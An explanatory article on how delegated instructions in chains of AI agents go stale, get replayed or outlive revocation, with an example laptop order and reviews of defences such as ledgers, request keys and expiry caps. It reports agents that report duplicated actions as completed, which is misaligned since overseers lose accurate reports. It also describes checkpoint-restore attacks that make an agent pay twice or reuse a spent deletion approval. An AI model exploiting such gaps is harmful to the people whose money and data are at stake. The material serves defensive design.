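# Freshness and expiry of instructions delegated through chains of AI agents

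## Why a valid signature does not show that an instruction is current

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by operating other software, for example to send messages, edit files or place orders. Agents also pass work to other agents. The person or organisation whose authority an agent uses is its principal. The sequence of handovers from the principal to the agent that finally acts is a delegation chain, and each handover is a hop. After two or three hops, the acting agent has probably never exchanged a message with the principal. It has only what the previous agent passed on, which is an instruction and some evidence that it came from someone entitled to give it.

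The evidence that an instruction came from the principal is usually a cryptographic signature. It works very well for that purpose, but it does not show whether she still wants the thing done. She may have changed her mind since, or the price of what she asked for may have gone up, and the instruction will look exactly as it did when she gave it.

### What a signature proves

A digital signature is data that a signer computes from a message with a private key, a secret number that only the signer holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which the signer can share freely. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets federal standards for signatures. Its *Digital Signatures* says a valid signature gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. The recipient can also use the signature to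 show a third party who signed. NIST's standard for the signature algorithm ML-DSA calls this non-repudiation.

Checking a signature is a calculation with three inputs:

Verify(public key, message, signature) → valid or invalid

The time of day is not among them, and neither is anything about the signer's present wishes. Run the same calculation half an hour later, or next year, and it gives the same answer. Writing the time into the message helps less than one might expect, because a signer can write any time at all. As Barker (2009), in *Recommendation for Digital Signature Timeliness*, pointed out, a stated signing time gives no assurance of when the signing happened unless the recipient can trust the time itself. (NIST (2025) proposed withdrawing Barker's document because outside standards now cover time-stamping more fully, but the point stands.)

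A signature also protects only the data it covers. *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a draft by Bucci, Caballero and Karp from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an identity-standards group, describes a deployed system that signed the permission and the request as separate documents. An adversary attached a different request to a valid set of permissions. Both documents could pass a signature check even though they did not belong together. A single signature over both fixed the problem.

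Instructions between agents often travel with a capability token, a signed or otherwise authenticated data object that lets its holder do stated things within stated limits, such as "order up to 40 laptops of this model from this supplier". An agent can delegate part of its task by issuing a further token to the next agent. Under the rule of attenuation, the new token may narrow the authority of the one it came from but never widen it. An agent with authority to buy 40 laptops can therefore authorise another to buy 10, but not 50.

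### The laptop order

At 09:00 a manager signs an instruction telling her assistant agent to order 40 laptops. At 09:05 the assistant delegates the job to a purchasing agent, which at 09:10 delegates it to an agent that deals with the supplier. Each agent signs its handover. At 09:20 the manager rechecks her budget and tells the assistant to cut the order to 25. The supplier agent has not received the change when it is ready to buy at 09:30. It checks the manager's signature and the two from the handovers, and all three are valid.

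Four properties of the order are easy to confuse. The order is *genuine* if the manager issued it, and *unaltered* if its content is what she signed. It is *fresh* if she issued it recently, or for this exchange, and nobody has used it before. It is *current* if she still wants it carried out when the agent acts.

The signatures show that the order is genuine and unaltered. Nothing that happens at 09:20 can change that, because the manager did sign an order for 40. Checking freshness also requires something such as a timestamp or a nonce (a value that should never repeat), and a record of which orders the agent has already carried out. The supplier agent's order would pass that check too, because it is half an hour old and unused. But it is not current, and the agent cannot tell, because it holds the same data it would hold if the manager had kept to 40.

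Attenuation does not help either. It compares each token with its parent, and both handovers passed because the parent and child tokens each covered 40 laptops. After 09:20, the last agent in the chain has authority for more laptops than the person at the top wants, even though no agent widened the authority it was given.

Security engineers have long treated verifying a signature and checking whether the signed thing is still in force as separate tasks. The usual example is a certificate, a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given party. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) divides certificate validation into distinct steps. One step verifies the issuer's signature. Another, labelled "currency and revocation", verifies that today's date falls within the validity period and that the issuer has not announced the certificate as invalid. This kind of currency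 is narrower than the kind that matters for an instruction. A certificate is in force until a date passes or its issuer publishes a withdrawal, and a computer can look up both. But the manager's order stopped being current when she changed her mind, before there was any record of it.

### Five ways the order can go wrong

The order for 40 can become wrong to carry out in at least five ways. In every row below, the order is genuine and unaltered, and the supplier agent places it at 09:30.

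| Failure | What happens in this version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replay: someone uses the order twice | The agent already bought 40 laptops at 09:12. A retry after a network error presents the same order again. | 80 laptops |
| Expiry: its time runs out | The manager set the order to lapse at 09:25. | A purchase outside the time she allowed, though she may still want it |
| Revocation: she withdraws it | At 09:20 she cancels the purchase. | 40 laptops that she does not want |
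| Supersession: she replaces it | At 09:20 she cuts the number to 25. | 15 laptops too many |
| Changed premise: a fact behind it changes | She approved the order at $900 a laptop. At 09:25 the supplier raises the price to $1,100. | $8,000 more than she agreed to |

The supplier agent can detect replay and expiry by itself if it keeps a record of past orders and has a reliable clock. To detect revocation, supersession or a changed premise, it needs information from elsewhere. That information comes from the manager when an order is cancelled or reduced, and from the supplier when the price changes. The manager may know less about the price than the agent does.

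An expiry time is the manager's guess, made at 09:00, about how long she will want the order carried out. If she guesses too short, the agent refuses a purchase she still wants, and if she guesses too long, the order stays valid after she has stopped wanting it.

The manager's revocation cancels this purchase but does not dismiss the agent, which may have other orders to place that morning. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes an agent's general authority from its authorisation for a particular action, and notes that the authorisation can go stale while the general authority remains unchanged. A system that checks only whether the agent is still an approved buyer will correctly confirm at 09:30 that it is, but will not detect that the purchase has been cancelled.

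A new order may fail to supersede the old one even when it reaches the supplier agent. Suppose the order for 25 laptops arrives as a separate signed order, with nothing to mark it as a replacement. The agent now holds two genuine, unaltered, unused orders and may buy 65 laptops. If the messages arrive out of sequence, it may treat the order for 40 as the later one.

The facts on which an authorisation depends, which *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) calls "premises", can change without anyone withdrawing the authorisation. The paper shows why checking these premises cannot replace checking the approval. In its main example, an agent prepares a software deployment and the owner then revokes the only approval for it. The software, its destination and its specification have not changed, so a check on their versions passes and the deployment goes ahead. After the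 price rise, by contrast, a check on the approval passes, and only a check on the price would reveal the problem.

Such failures occur in deployed products. Santos-Grueiro examined 17 security advisories from three agent products, all for flaws that have since been fixed. In five, an approval stayed in effect after the facts it was based on had changed, such as when a script was rewritten or a policy was tightened. In the other 12, the approval had never covered what the agent executed, and no change over time was involved. Published advisories give little idea of how often these failures happen.

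### The gap between check and use

Programmers have known an older form of this problem for decades as the time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, or TOCTOU. *CWE-367*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses, defines it as a flaw in which a program checks the state of a resource before using it, but the state can change in between in a way that invalidates the check. The classic case is a program that runs with full administrator rights on behalf of ordinary users. It first checks whether the user may write to a certain file, then opens the file by name. An attacker who swaps the file for a link to a different one between those two steps gets the program to write where the user has no right to write, even though the check was correct when the program made it. MITRE recommends locking the resource before checking it, so that the program uses the same resource it checked. Where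 that is impossible, shortening the gap between check and use makes an attack harder but does not remove the flaw.

Language-model agents have such gaps between one tool call and the next. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) was the first study of the flaw in these agents. Lilienthal and Hong took the 97 tasks in an existing agent benchmark, AgentDojo, and dropped those built around planted instructions and those with fewer than two tool calls. That left 66 realistic tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work. They read the correct sequence of calls for each task, looking for places where an early call reads something, such as a calendar, and a later call assumes it has not changed. They counted at least one such place in 56 of the 66 tasks. A change at the wrong moment could spoil those tasks, but this does not mean that anyone had exploited the flaw. In the Slack tasks, the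 gap between the two calls averaged 1.7 seconds, and merging both calls into a single tool cut it to 0.07 seconds.

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, puts only two papers in this category: Lilienthal and Hong's, and a follow-up that found the same race condition in ten open-source browser agents, where a web page can change between the agent's plan and its click. Both papers study agents whose information about the world is out of date, whereas in the laptop order the agent's authority is out of date.

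Bucci and colleagues apply the time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem to authority in their threat model. In what they call "Governance TOCTOU", the authority that a system checked at issuance is not the authority present at execution. This can happen without an attacker. Their concern is "the valid request made for an invalid reason", in a system where every component works as designed. MITRE's best remedy, locking, has no obvious counterpart here, since nobody can stop a manager from changing their mind between the check and the execution.

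According to the threat model, delegated authority can fail in five ways, and each gets worse over time. Authority may lack proper bounds, for instance when a grant has no end date and remains in force after the reason for it is gone. It may lack attestation, meaning a verifiable record that ties the purchase to the approval behind it. Systems may fail to enforce authority, typically by checking permission only at the start of a session. Authentication may fail, or it may succeed and mislead, because proof of who is acting does not prove that they should still be acting. Finally, an agent may misinterpret a formally valid instruction.

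Two of the patterns within these categories closely fit the laptop order. In "stale authority continuation", the credential is valid and the policy check passes, but the conditions that justified the grant no longer hold. In "ghost execution", the purpose itself has ended, as when a colleague finds 40 unused laptops in a storeroom at 09:15 and the agent still buys 40 more. Bucci and colleagues attribute both patterns to confusing how long a credential lasts with how long a mission lasts. Software can renew an agent's access token at 03:00 without human involvement. The renewal lets the agent keep logging in, but it does not reauthorise the mission someone set up at 09:00.

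The document is an editor's draft that argues from cases and contains no measurements, so it cannot show how common these problems are. Its main requirement is that systems evaluate authority when the agent acts, though the draft acknowledges that no design can entirely remove the race between a request and a revocation. A check at 09:30 would have caught the change the manager made at 09:20, but it might well miss one she made a second before the check.

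### Why chains make it worse

A single agent working directly for the manager could also act on an old order, but a chain adds delay. The supplier agent received its order at 09:10 and acted at 09:30. That gap of 1,200 seconds is about 700 times the average that Lilienthal and Hong measured between two tool calls. Their method of merging the two steps does not work here because the approval happens in the manager's office and the purchase happens two delegations away.

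Every hop also leaves a copy of the instruction. By 09:10 the assistant, the purchasing agent and the supplier agent each hold some version of the order, and the correction at 09:20 reaches only the assistant. More copies may sit in logs and configuration files. In NIST's *Back to the Future* (2026), Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo warn that organisations often leave agents' tokens unprotected in such places, and that many are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who obtains them. Agents that retain information between tasks keep copies too. *Always-On Agents*, a survey of such agents by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), notes that a stored credential can grant access long after the user meant it to lapse, and that agents rarely recheck how fresh such records are.

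The supplier agent deals with the purchasing agent and may have no address for the principal, the manager. If it hears nothing after 09:10, it cannot tell whether she still wants 40 laptops or her correction is stuck further up the chain. Many agents run only for the length of their task, so the purchasing agent may have shut down at 09:11, removing the only link between the assistant and the supplier agent. Fisher and Galluzzo note that deployers often forget to make the credentials as short-lived as the agents. The manager's meaning can also become less clear each time one agent rewords the order for the next.

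Finally, the manager may become unable to correct the agents while they are still working. She may board a plane at 09:25, or fall ill at 09:15 and never send the correction she would have sent. Bucci and colleagues want systems to track "subject agency state", meaning how far the person behind a delegation can still authorise, redirect or revoke it. They distinguish five states: normal, temporarily unavailable, impaired, unresponsive and permanently incapacitated. During a short, expected absence, her earlier instructions stand. If she seems impaired, the agent keeps to what she approved in advance for that situation and holds any new instructions. If she stops responding altogether, authority passes to someone she named beforehand. They would infer the state from signs such as responsiveness and habits of use, but they leave open who has the right to make that judgment. All this is surely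 too much for an order of laptops, but it may be reasonable for an agent that pays an elderly person's bills.

One remedy is to ask her before every purchase, but Fisher and Galluzzo warn against relying on this too heavily, because people who get many approval requests learn to click "allow" without reading them. If she approved a purchase that way at 09:30, her approval would be genuine, unaltered and fresh, but the supplier agent would still not know how many laptops she wants.

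## Preventing an instruction from being used twice

Anyone who can copy a signed instruction can try to use it again. In a simple case from *A Taxonomy of Replay Attacks* (Syverson, 1994), Ann signs a request to transfer money, and an eavesdropper who has copied the request sends it again later, with her signature still valid. A retry after a network error can also send the same request twice, without any attacker.

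Protocol designers had worked out most of the remedies by the early 1990s. Each lets the recipient tell a repeated message from a new one, which is usually enough for ordinary programs but not for AI agents. An agent that does not know whether its request went through may write a new request for the same thing, with a new identifier and token.

### An old key passed off as a new one

In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol that lets two computers, A and B, start an encrypted conversation. Both trust a server, which shares one long-term secret key with A and another with B. The protocol has five messages:

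1. A sends the server a request to talk to B, along with a nonce.
2. The server creates a session key for this conversation and sends it to A with A's nonce, encrypted so that only A can read it. The message also contains a packet for B, which holds the same session key and A's name, encrypted under B's long-term key.
3. A forwards the packet to B.
4. B sends A a nonce of its own, encrypted with the session key.
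5. A returns that nonce minus one, also encrypted, to show that it has the session key.

*Timestamps in Key Distribution Protocols* (Denning and Sacco, 1981) considers what happens if a session key leaks. Suppose an intruder recorded message 3 of an old conversation and later worked out its session key. The intruder sends the old message to B, who can decrypt it correctly because the server did create it. B replies with a nonce, and the intruder can answer because it has the old key. B then treats the intruder as A. The intruder could keep doing this indefinitely, as *Authentication Revisited* (Schroeder, Gifford and Needham) acknowledges when it discusses a solution.

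The protocol already used nonces, but they protected only A. A's nonce comes back in message 2, so A knows that the session key is new. B doesn't contribute a nonce until message 4, after it has accepted the packet.

Burrows, Abadi and Needham (1990), in *A Logic of Authentication*, devised a formal logic that exposes gaps like this one. In the logic, a computer "believes" a statement if it is entitled to act as though the statement were true. A statement is fresh if nobody sent it in any message before the current run of the protocol. Encryption or a signature establishes only that someone once said something. Getting further requires what Burrows and colleagues call the nonce-verification rule:

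If P believes that X is fresh, and P believes that Q once said X, then P believes that Q believes X.

B cannot apply the rule to the packet in message 3 because B does not know whether anything in it is fresh. The proof that the protocol works is valid only if we assume that the session key is new.

The important step for delegated instructions is the inference from "Q said this recently" to "Q still believes it". Burrows and colleagues justify it by assuming that beliefs don't change during a protocol run. That is reasonable for five messages that take about a second. It fails for the laptop order because the order takes half an hour to reach the supplier and the manager changes her mind after 20 minutes.

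### Timestamps, nonces, sequence numbers and keys

Denning and Sacco's remedy was to have the server put the time in the packet, so that B can reject an old one. This also makes messages 4 and 5 unnecessary. B needs only a fairly accurate clock and a limit on how old a packet may be. Until a packet reaches that limit, however, B will accept it every time someone sends it. A protocol catalogue from LSV, a French computer science laboratory, lists an attack that Gavin Lowe published in 1997, in which an intruder immediately resends message 3 and B accepts it as a request for a second conversation. To prevent this, B must also remember every packet it has accepted until that packet expires. A supplier agent would need the same kind of record, because a retry of the laptop order would probably arrive within a minute, inside any window wide enough to allow for slow networks and clock error.

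A nonce removes the need for synchronised clocks. Paulson (2022), in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I*, uses the example of a car key. The key fob announces itself, and the car generates a random number, encrypts it under a shared key and sends it to the fob. The fob decrypts the number and returns it. A recording of an earlier reply fails because the number is different each time. The car has to store the number only until it gets an answer. Open Cloud's *Authentication Protocols* describes a protocol in which each side sends its own clock reading as the number and later checks the returned value against the same clock.

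This challenge and response works only if the other party is there to answer. Neuman and Stubblebine (1993), in *A Note on the Use of Timestamps as Nonces*, defend timestamps because some protocols allow repeated authentication without repeated requests, and these protocols need timestamps. In a delegation chain, a challenge also tests only the agent that answers it. If the supplier agent challenges the purchasing agent at 09:30, a correct answer proves that the purchasing agent is present but proves nothing about the manager, who has sent nothing down the chain since 09:00. To learn anything about her, the agents would have to pass the challenge all the way up to her and bring back her answer.

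Sequence numbers let a recipient reject repeated messages without relying on clocks or an extra exchange with the sender. The sender numbers its messages, and the recipient stores the highest number it has accepted from that sender and rejects anything that is not higher. This also keeps a late message from overriding the one that replaced it. If the manager's order for 40 laptops is number 7 and her replacement order for 25 is number 8, an agent that has accepted number 8 will reject number 7 when it arrives late. But a recipient that loses its counter in a crash can no longer tell old messages from new ones, and a strict counter rejects genuine messages that arrive out of order. The numbers also have to come from whoever issued the original instruction. If the purchasing agent numbers its own messages, a second request for the same laptops gets the next number and the recipient accepts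 it.

Binding a token to a private key protects against theft because, unlike a bearer token, the bound token works only for someone who can prove they hold that key, usually by signing a challenge. Ratify's *Challenges & freshness* describes such a scheme for agents. The verifier sends 32 random bytes and the time. The agent signs both, together with its own identifier, and presents the signature with the certificate that delegates authority to it. By default, the verifier accepts the signature for 300 seconds and tolerates clocks off by up to 60 seconds.

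Ratify does not require verifiers to store used challenges, because drones and other devices that work offline could not share such a record. According to its documentation, replays remain possible within the time check's five-minute window, and it is up to applications to catch them with request identifiers. The same page's claim that the check "completely eliminates the replay class of attack" is therefore too strong. Binding a token to a key also does not stop its rightful holder from using it twice, as happens when an agent retries.

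Syverson also shows that checking freshness stops only what he calls classic replays, in which the attacker reuses a message from an earlier run. An attacker can also run two exchanges at once and move messages between them, so that every message is recent. For example, someone might send the laptop order to two supplier agents at 09:10. Neither agent has a record of the order, so both would accept it. To prevent this, the order needs to name the agent it is for, or the two agents need to share a record.

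### Eighty laptops from two single-use tokens

Suppose that before each purchase, the supplier agent must get a single-use token from an authorisation service. At 09:12 it presents the first token and the supplier books 40 laptops, but the network loses the supplier's acknowledgement. The agent can't tell whether the purchase went through, so it asks the authorisation service again for permission to buy 40 laptops. The service has recorded that the first token is spent, but not that the manager's approval has been used. It confirms that she approved the purchase and issues a second token. The supplier then books another 40 laptops, even though the agent has used each token only once.

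Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, call this semantic replay: an authorisation takes effect more often than its budget allows, whatever tokens carry it. Their system, CapLease, counts uses of the approval rather than uses of a token. It identifies an authorisation by three things:

- **Action:** the operation with all its details, the resource it affects and the person it is for.
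- **Confirmation event:** the particular occasion on which that person approved the action.
- **Budget:** the number of times the agent may carry the action out.

For the laptops, the action is an order for 40 of a given model from a given supplier on the manager's behalf, the confirmation is her approval at 09:00, and the budget is one. CapLease keeps this in a ledger, a database that survives crashes and holds only one record for each combination of action and confirmation. If the agent asks a second time, the ledger returns the existing record and creates no new authority. Delegation draws on the same budget, so the purchasing agent cannot keep the right to place the order after passing that right on.

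Each permitted use goes through three states:

1. **Issued.** The use is available, and the manager can still revoke it.
2. **Prepared.** Just before contacting the supplier, the agent claims the use. The ledger does this in one indivisible step, so if two agents try at once, only one succeeds. The ledger also computes a request key, an identifier that the agent must send with the order.
3. **Committed.** The supplier has returned a receipt with the same request key, and the ledger has checked it. The purchase itself took effect earlier, when the supplier booked it.

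If the acknowledgement is lost, the use stays in the prepared state, and the agent resends the order with the original request key. A supplier that has already handled that key returns the earlier result and books nothing new. Engineers call such a service idempotent. The payment company Stripe works this way and also rejects a repeated key if the request details have changed.

CapLease aims to guarantee three bounds for every authorisation:

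number of effects ≤ number of uses admitted ≤ number of uses issued ≤ budget

On its own, the ledger can enforce the limits on issuing and admitting uses, as long as it never loses or reverses a record. The limit on effects also depends on the supplier. If the supplier ignores request keys, a resent order may produce a second delivery, which the ledger cannot prevent. When Xu and colleagues tested a service that did not recognise repeated keys, it produced duplicates. With a service that did recognise them, they found no duplicates across 12,000 schedules in which they killed and restarted processes, covering 12 points of failure.

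### How often agents ask again

To find out how often agents cause this problem, Xu and colleagues tested models from three families on 282 high-risk actions, including payments, messages, credential changes and deletions. They combined each action with four kinds of uncertain outcome and ran every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 10,152 runs.

The agents proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8% of runs in which something had already gone wrong. The rate was 58.0% after a lost acknowledgement, 46.0% after a timeout, 31.0% after an ambiguous result and 24.0% after delegation or a restart. The overall rate ranged from 36% to 44% across the model families. These figures do not measure how often agents repeat actions in ordinary work.

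In a separate test, Xu and colleagues ran 282 workflows through several controls. One was SUDP, an existing design in which each grant works only once, for one exact operation. Another was a server ledger that keeps the same records as CapLease but gives the agent only a reference to them, whereas CapLease gives the agent a signed copy of the terms. The table shows how often each control let a violation through.

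| Control | Unauthorised first action | Altered details | New token for a spent approval | Same token used twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Authority check only | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Record of uses only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SUDP | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| CapLease with authority check | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Server ledger | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The round numbers mostly follow from the designs. A service with no record of spent approvals has no basis for refusing a second token, so SUDP was bound to fail in that column. In the last two rows, the server ledger protected as well as CapLease, so the protection comes from the durable records, not the token format. An organisation that already sends every purchase through one server could add the records there without changing its tokens.

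Before acting on a second proposal for the same purchase, the agent could check the supplier's order history to avoid buying twice. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live* (Li, 2026) tested whether agents do this, in 25,930 runs with nine models and six simulated services. After a lost acknowledgement, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they nearly always checked before retrying. When the first request was still on its way, the same models duplicated it in 56% of runs, ranging from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7. When the network delivered a single request twice, they ended up with duplicates in 74% of runs. In that case the agent sees no error and has no reason to check.

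Li proves that checking alone cannot solve the problem of delayed requests. Suppose the agent's order times out at 09:12, and the agent finds nothing in the order history at 09:13. The order may be lost, or it may be in a queue and the supplier will book it at 09:20, but the agent can't tell which. If the agent always gets the laptops within some time T when the order is lost, it must reorder within that time, so it will also reorder when the first order is only delayed. The agent will end up with 80 laptops whenever the delay is longer than T plus the time the order history takes to update.

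Waiting helps only if the agent knows how long a request can take. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, software that waited two minutes before checking got 99% of runs right. Li then drew delays from a range of 40 seconds to two hours. Waiting up to an hour still left duplicates in 16% of runs, and the average run took about 50 simulated minutes.

Request keys worked much better. Four models produced duplicates in 28% of runs when only a few operations accepted keys, and in 4% when every operation did. In the tests with delayed requests, agents retried with the original key 432 times and never caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key, or that made up a new key for the retry, for instance by adding "-retry1" to the old one. This is a good reason to have a ledger generate the key, as CapLease does, instead of the model.

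People are unlikely to catch these mistakes from the agents' reports. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed. Extra safeguards can also make duplicates more common. Li added a software layer that notified the model it would check before any repeat, but this check could not detect delayed requests either. With the layer, GPT-6 Sol asked a human for help less often, and its duplicates from delayed requests rose from 50% to 71%.

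### Recognising the same action

CapLease works only if the ledger can match two requests for the same action, even when they are worded differently. For example, one order might name the supplier and a repeat of it might give the supplier's account number. The check for repeats fails if the ledger records these as different actions. The ledger can also wrongly match orders for two different purchases, which blocks a purchase that the manager wants.

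Xu and colleagues tested this on 324 pairs of equivalent requests and 324 pairs with different effects, covering 27 high-risk tools. CapLease failed to recognize 13.9% of the equivalent pairs (about 45) before they added rules specific to each tool, and 0.9% (about three) afterward. It never mistook different actions for the same one, though zero errors in 324 pairs is still compatible with a true error rate of nearly 1%. Someone also has to write the rules for each tool, and a company's own purchasing system may be messier than the tools in the test. CapLease rejects requests whose effects it cannot determine.

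The confirmation event has to be reliable too. If the manager wants another 40 laptops next week, the action is identical and only her new approval distinguishes it from a replay. But if her phone resends Monday's approval after a network error and the service records it as a second approval, the agent gets a second budget. Xu and colleagues assume that this does not happen and that people describe the tools correctly. When they deliberately labelled tools with side effects as read-only, 97% of 9,584 security test cases ended in an unsafe action.

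Refusing a repeated instruction can leave an agent stuck, because the refusal may not indicate whether the agent has done its job. On 100 tasks under attack, agents safely completed 9 when they received a bare refusal, 37 when the refusal came with structured feedback, and 55 when they could also use the reason for the refusal to plan again.

### Restoring an agent from a saved copy

Many agent frameworks save checkpoints, copies of an agent's state that it can return to after a crash or a mistake. Restoring a checkpoint removes the agent's memory of what it did after the checkpoint was saved, but does not undo the effects of those actions on the outside world.

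*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that makes an agent pay twice. An agent transfers $500 to Bob, then asks a service that Bob controls to confirm receipt. The service returns a malformed reply that crashes the agent, and the framework restores it to a checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent then pays again. The bank would have recognised a repeated reference number, but the agent generates a new one, so Bob receives $1,000. The attack was tested against a simulated bank, using the coding agent Claude Code running the model Qwen3-32B. The agent made a second payment in all 10 trials with a restored checkpoint and in none of the 10 without one. Turning off the model's random sampling does not reliably prevent this, because rounding differences in the hardware can still change its output.

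Restoring a checkpoint can also bring back a used approval. In another example, a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent uses the single-use approval token. An employee then rewinds the agent to the moment just after the approval, when it still had the token and no memory of using it, and directs it to delete a different customer's data. This worked in both attempts when the server checked only the token's signature. Two attempts are very few, but a signature check alone could not have caught the reuse. When the server kept a list of used tokens, it rejected the reuse. The token also did not specify whose data the agent could delete. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) treats these as separate requirements: a system must tie an approval to the content of the action, and must also make sure that the approval counts only once.

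Changing when the agent saves its state does not solve this problem. *Safe to Resume* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested saving before and after the action in 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and caused a failure between the two steps every time. When the agent acted first, recovery went wrong in 90 workflows, typically because the agent had no record of the action and repeated it. When it saved first, recovery went wrong in 93, because the agent had a record of something it had never done. In the laptop example, the first error would result in 80 laptops and the second in none.

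Such failures may be much rarer in everyday use. Wu and colleagues also restored agents at random points in 1,735 runs of ordinary benchmark tasks. In 2.3% of the runs, they found outside effects that the restored agent had no record of. But most of the tasks involved local files and simulated environments, where there was little to duplicate. The rate would presumably be higher for an agent that mainly places orders.

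The record of what an agent has spent must therefore be stored outside anything that someone might restore. With CapLease, a restored agent that asks to buy the laptops again finds its old record and its old request key in the ledger. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, apply the same principle to agents that rewrite or copy themselves. A restored agent counts as a new generation with a new sequence number, even if its code is identical to an earlier version. It needs a new authorisation and does not get back any budget that earlier generations spent. Copies must divide the remaining budget, because two copies that each inherited a limit of 100 could otherwise spend 200. Zhu and Wang prove that this design works if every action goes through the ledger and the ledger never loses a record.

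Few designs address the problem. Ding and colleagues found that only 27 of the 435 works in their survey included any way to roll an agent back, and they call rollback the least studied operation they cover.

The ledger remains a weak point because restoring an old backup can erase the record that an approval was spent. Zheng and colleagues cite a related bug in HashiCorp's Vault, a widely used system for storing passwords and keys. If an administrator used a single-use token to back up Vault's database, restoring that backup brought the token back, and nobody could revoke it. A ledger of spent approvals is also a database that any sensible administrator will back up. If a disk fails at noon and the administrator restores the copy from 09:00, any approval used since then, such as the manager's approval for 40 laptops, can be used again.

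## Expiry times and renewal along a chain

A record of used approvals stops an agent from placing the laptop order twice, but it doesn't limit how long an unused approval stays valid. Most token designs therefore include an expiry time, after which services refuse the token. This limits how long an agent can act on an order the manager no longer wants. In a delegation chain, the limit depends on the lifetime each agent chose when it passed the order on, and on who can renew the tokens if the job takes longer than planned.

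### How a chain gets its expiry time

Many current designs borrow from macaroons, a kind of token that Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Macaroons* for sharing access to cloud services. A macaroon contains an identifier and a list of conditions, called caveats, such as "only before 10:00". It ends with a tag, which comes from a message authentication code (MAC), a function that combines data with a secret key so that nobody without the key can compute the same result. The tags form a chain:

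1. The supplier's ordering service picks a secret key and computes tag₀ = MAC(key, identifier).
2. Anyone who holds the macaroon can add a caveat by using the current tag as the next key: tag₁ = MAC(tag₀, caveat₁). They pass on the caveat and tag₁, but not tag₀.
3. The next agent adds its own caveat in the same way: tag₂ = MAC(tag₁, caveat₂).
4. When the macaroon comes back with an order, the service recomputes all the tags from its secret key, compares the last one and checks that every caveat is true.

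An agent can add a caveat without contacting anyone, because it already has the tag it needs, but it cannot remove an earlier agent's caveat, because that would take a tag it never received. Since every caveat must be true, a macaroon with the caveats "before 10:00" and "before 09:35" stops working at 09:35. Madden (2024) gives the same rule for macaroons used with OAuth, the common standard for letting one program use another on a person's behalf. The effective expiry is the earliest of the original time and any that later holders added.

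Anyone who checks a macaroon's MAC needs the key that made it, and could also use that key to make new macaroons. This is fine when a service checks its own tokens but awkward when several organisations must check them, a problem that signatures avoid.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, describe a system that uses signatures and issues a separate token for each tool call that an agent proposes. The token names the agent, the action, the resource, the stated purpose and the session. It also has an issue time, an expiry time and a maximum number of calls. In their banking example, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. An agent can delegate to another agent in the same session if the child token meets five conditions:

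- the action is the same as the parent's
- the resource is the same
- the number of calls is no higher
- the expiry time is no later
- the number of further handovers allowed is strictly lower

The fourth condition applies at every hop, so the last token cannot outlast the first. The fifth ensures that the chain ends.

Before each call, a gateway checks every token in the chain, from last to first, without relying on earlier results. At each hop it checks the signature, checks that nobody has revoked the token, and compares the token's limits with a copy of the parent's limits saved at the handover. It then checks the first token against the public key of the service that issued it. Checking a three-level chain took a median of 0.15 milliseconds, so there is little reason to skip the work. But the saved limits date from the handover, and the manager may have changed her mind since then.

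AgentCap rejects a request for more time than the parent has left. Yakung (2026), in *Agent Credential Attestation Protocol (ACAP)*, proposes shortening the request instead:

child's expiry = min(time requested, parent's expiry)

### The laptop order with a time limit

Suppose the manager's token for the 40 laptops ends at 10:00 and the agents follow Yakung's rule:

| Time | Handover | Expiry requested | Parent's expiry | Expiry granted |
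|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:05 | Assistant to purchasing agent | 09:35 (30 minutes) | 10:00 | 09:35 |
| 09:10 | Purchasing agent to supplier agent | 10:10 (60 minutes) | 09:35 | 09:35 |

Computers' clocks differ slightly, so services usually accept a token for a short time after it expires. With a tolerance of 60 seconds, the supplier agent can use its token until 09:36, which is 16 minutes after the manager cut the order to 25, so its purchase of 40 laptops at 09:30 goes through. The expiry time limits the damage, since the agent could not have made that purchase at 11:00, but changing the order does not make the token expire any sooner.

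The assistant set the 09:35 limit. If it had passed on all the time it had, the order would have been usable until 10:01. Any agent in the chain can shorten the time for every agent after it, so any of them can cause an order to expire while the manager still wants it. If the assistant had allowed 20 minutes, the supplier agent's token would have expired at 09:25, five minutes before the agent was ready to buy. Longer chains make this more likely, because the shortest estimate always determines the expiry time and each handover uses up some of what remains.

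For very short tokens, the clock tolerance matters more than the lifetime. Yakung recommends a tolerance of at most 60 seconds and forbids more than 300. A 30-second token like the one in AgentCap's banking example would last 90 seconds with the first tolerance and five and a half minutes with the second. Few networked computers need that much tolerance. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, estimates that an ordinary computer clock drifts by about 1.7 seconds a day if uncorrected, and that standard time synchronisation keeps it within a tenth of a second.

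Capping a child's expiry guarantees only that the child will not outlast the expiry time its parent had when the child was issued. Yakung overstates the cap's effect when it says that revoking the parent "effectively expires all descendants", even if nobody looks up the revocation. When the manager revokes her token at 09:20, the purchasing agent's token still expires at 09:35, and a service that checks only the time will accept it for another 15 minutes.

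### Choosing a lifetime

A shorter token lifetime reduces how long an old order stays usable, but the job then requires more tokens. The table assumes an eight-hour job and a clock tolerance of 60 seconds. It also assumes that the person who gave the order changes their mind just after an agent receives a token, and that there is no renewal afterwards.

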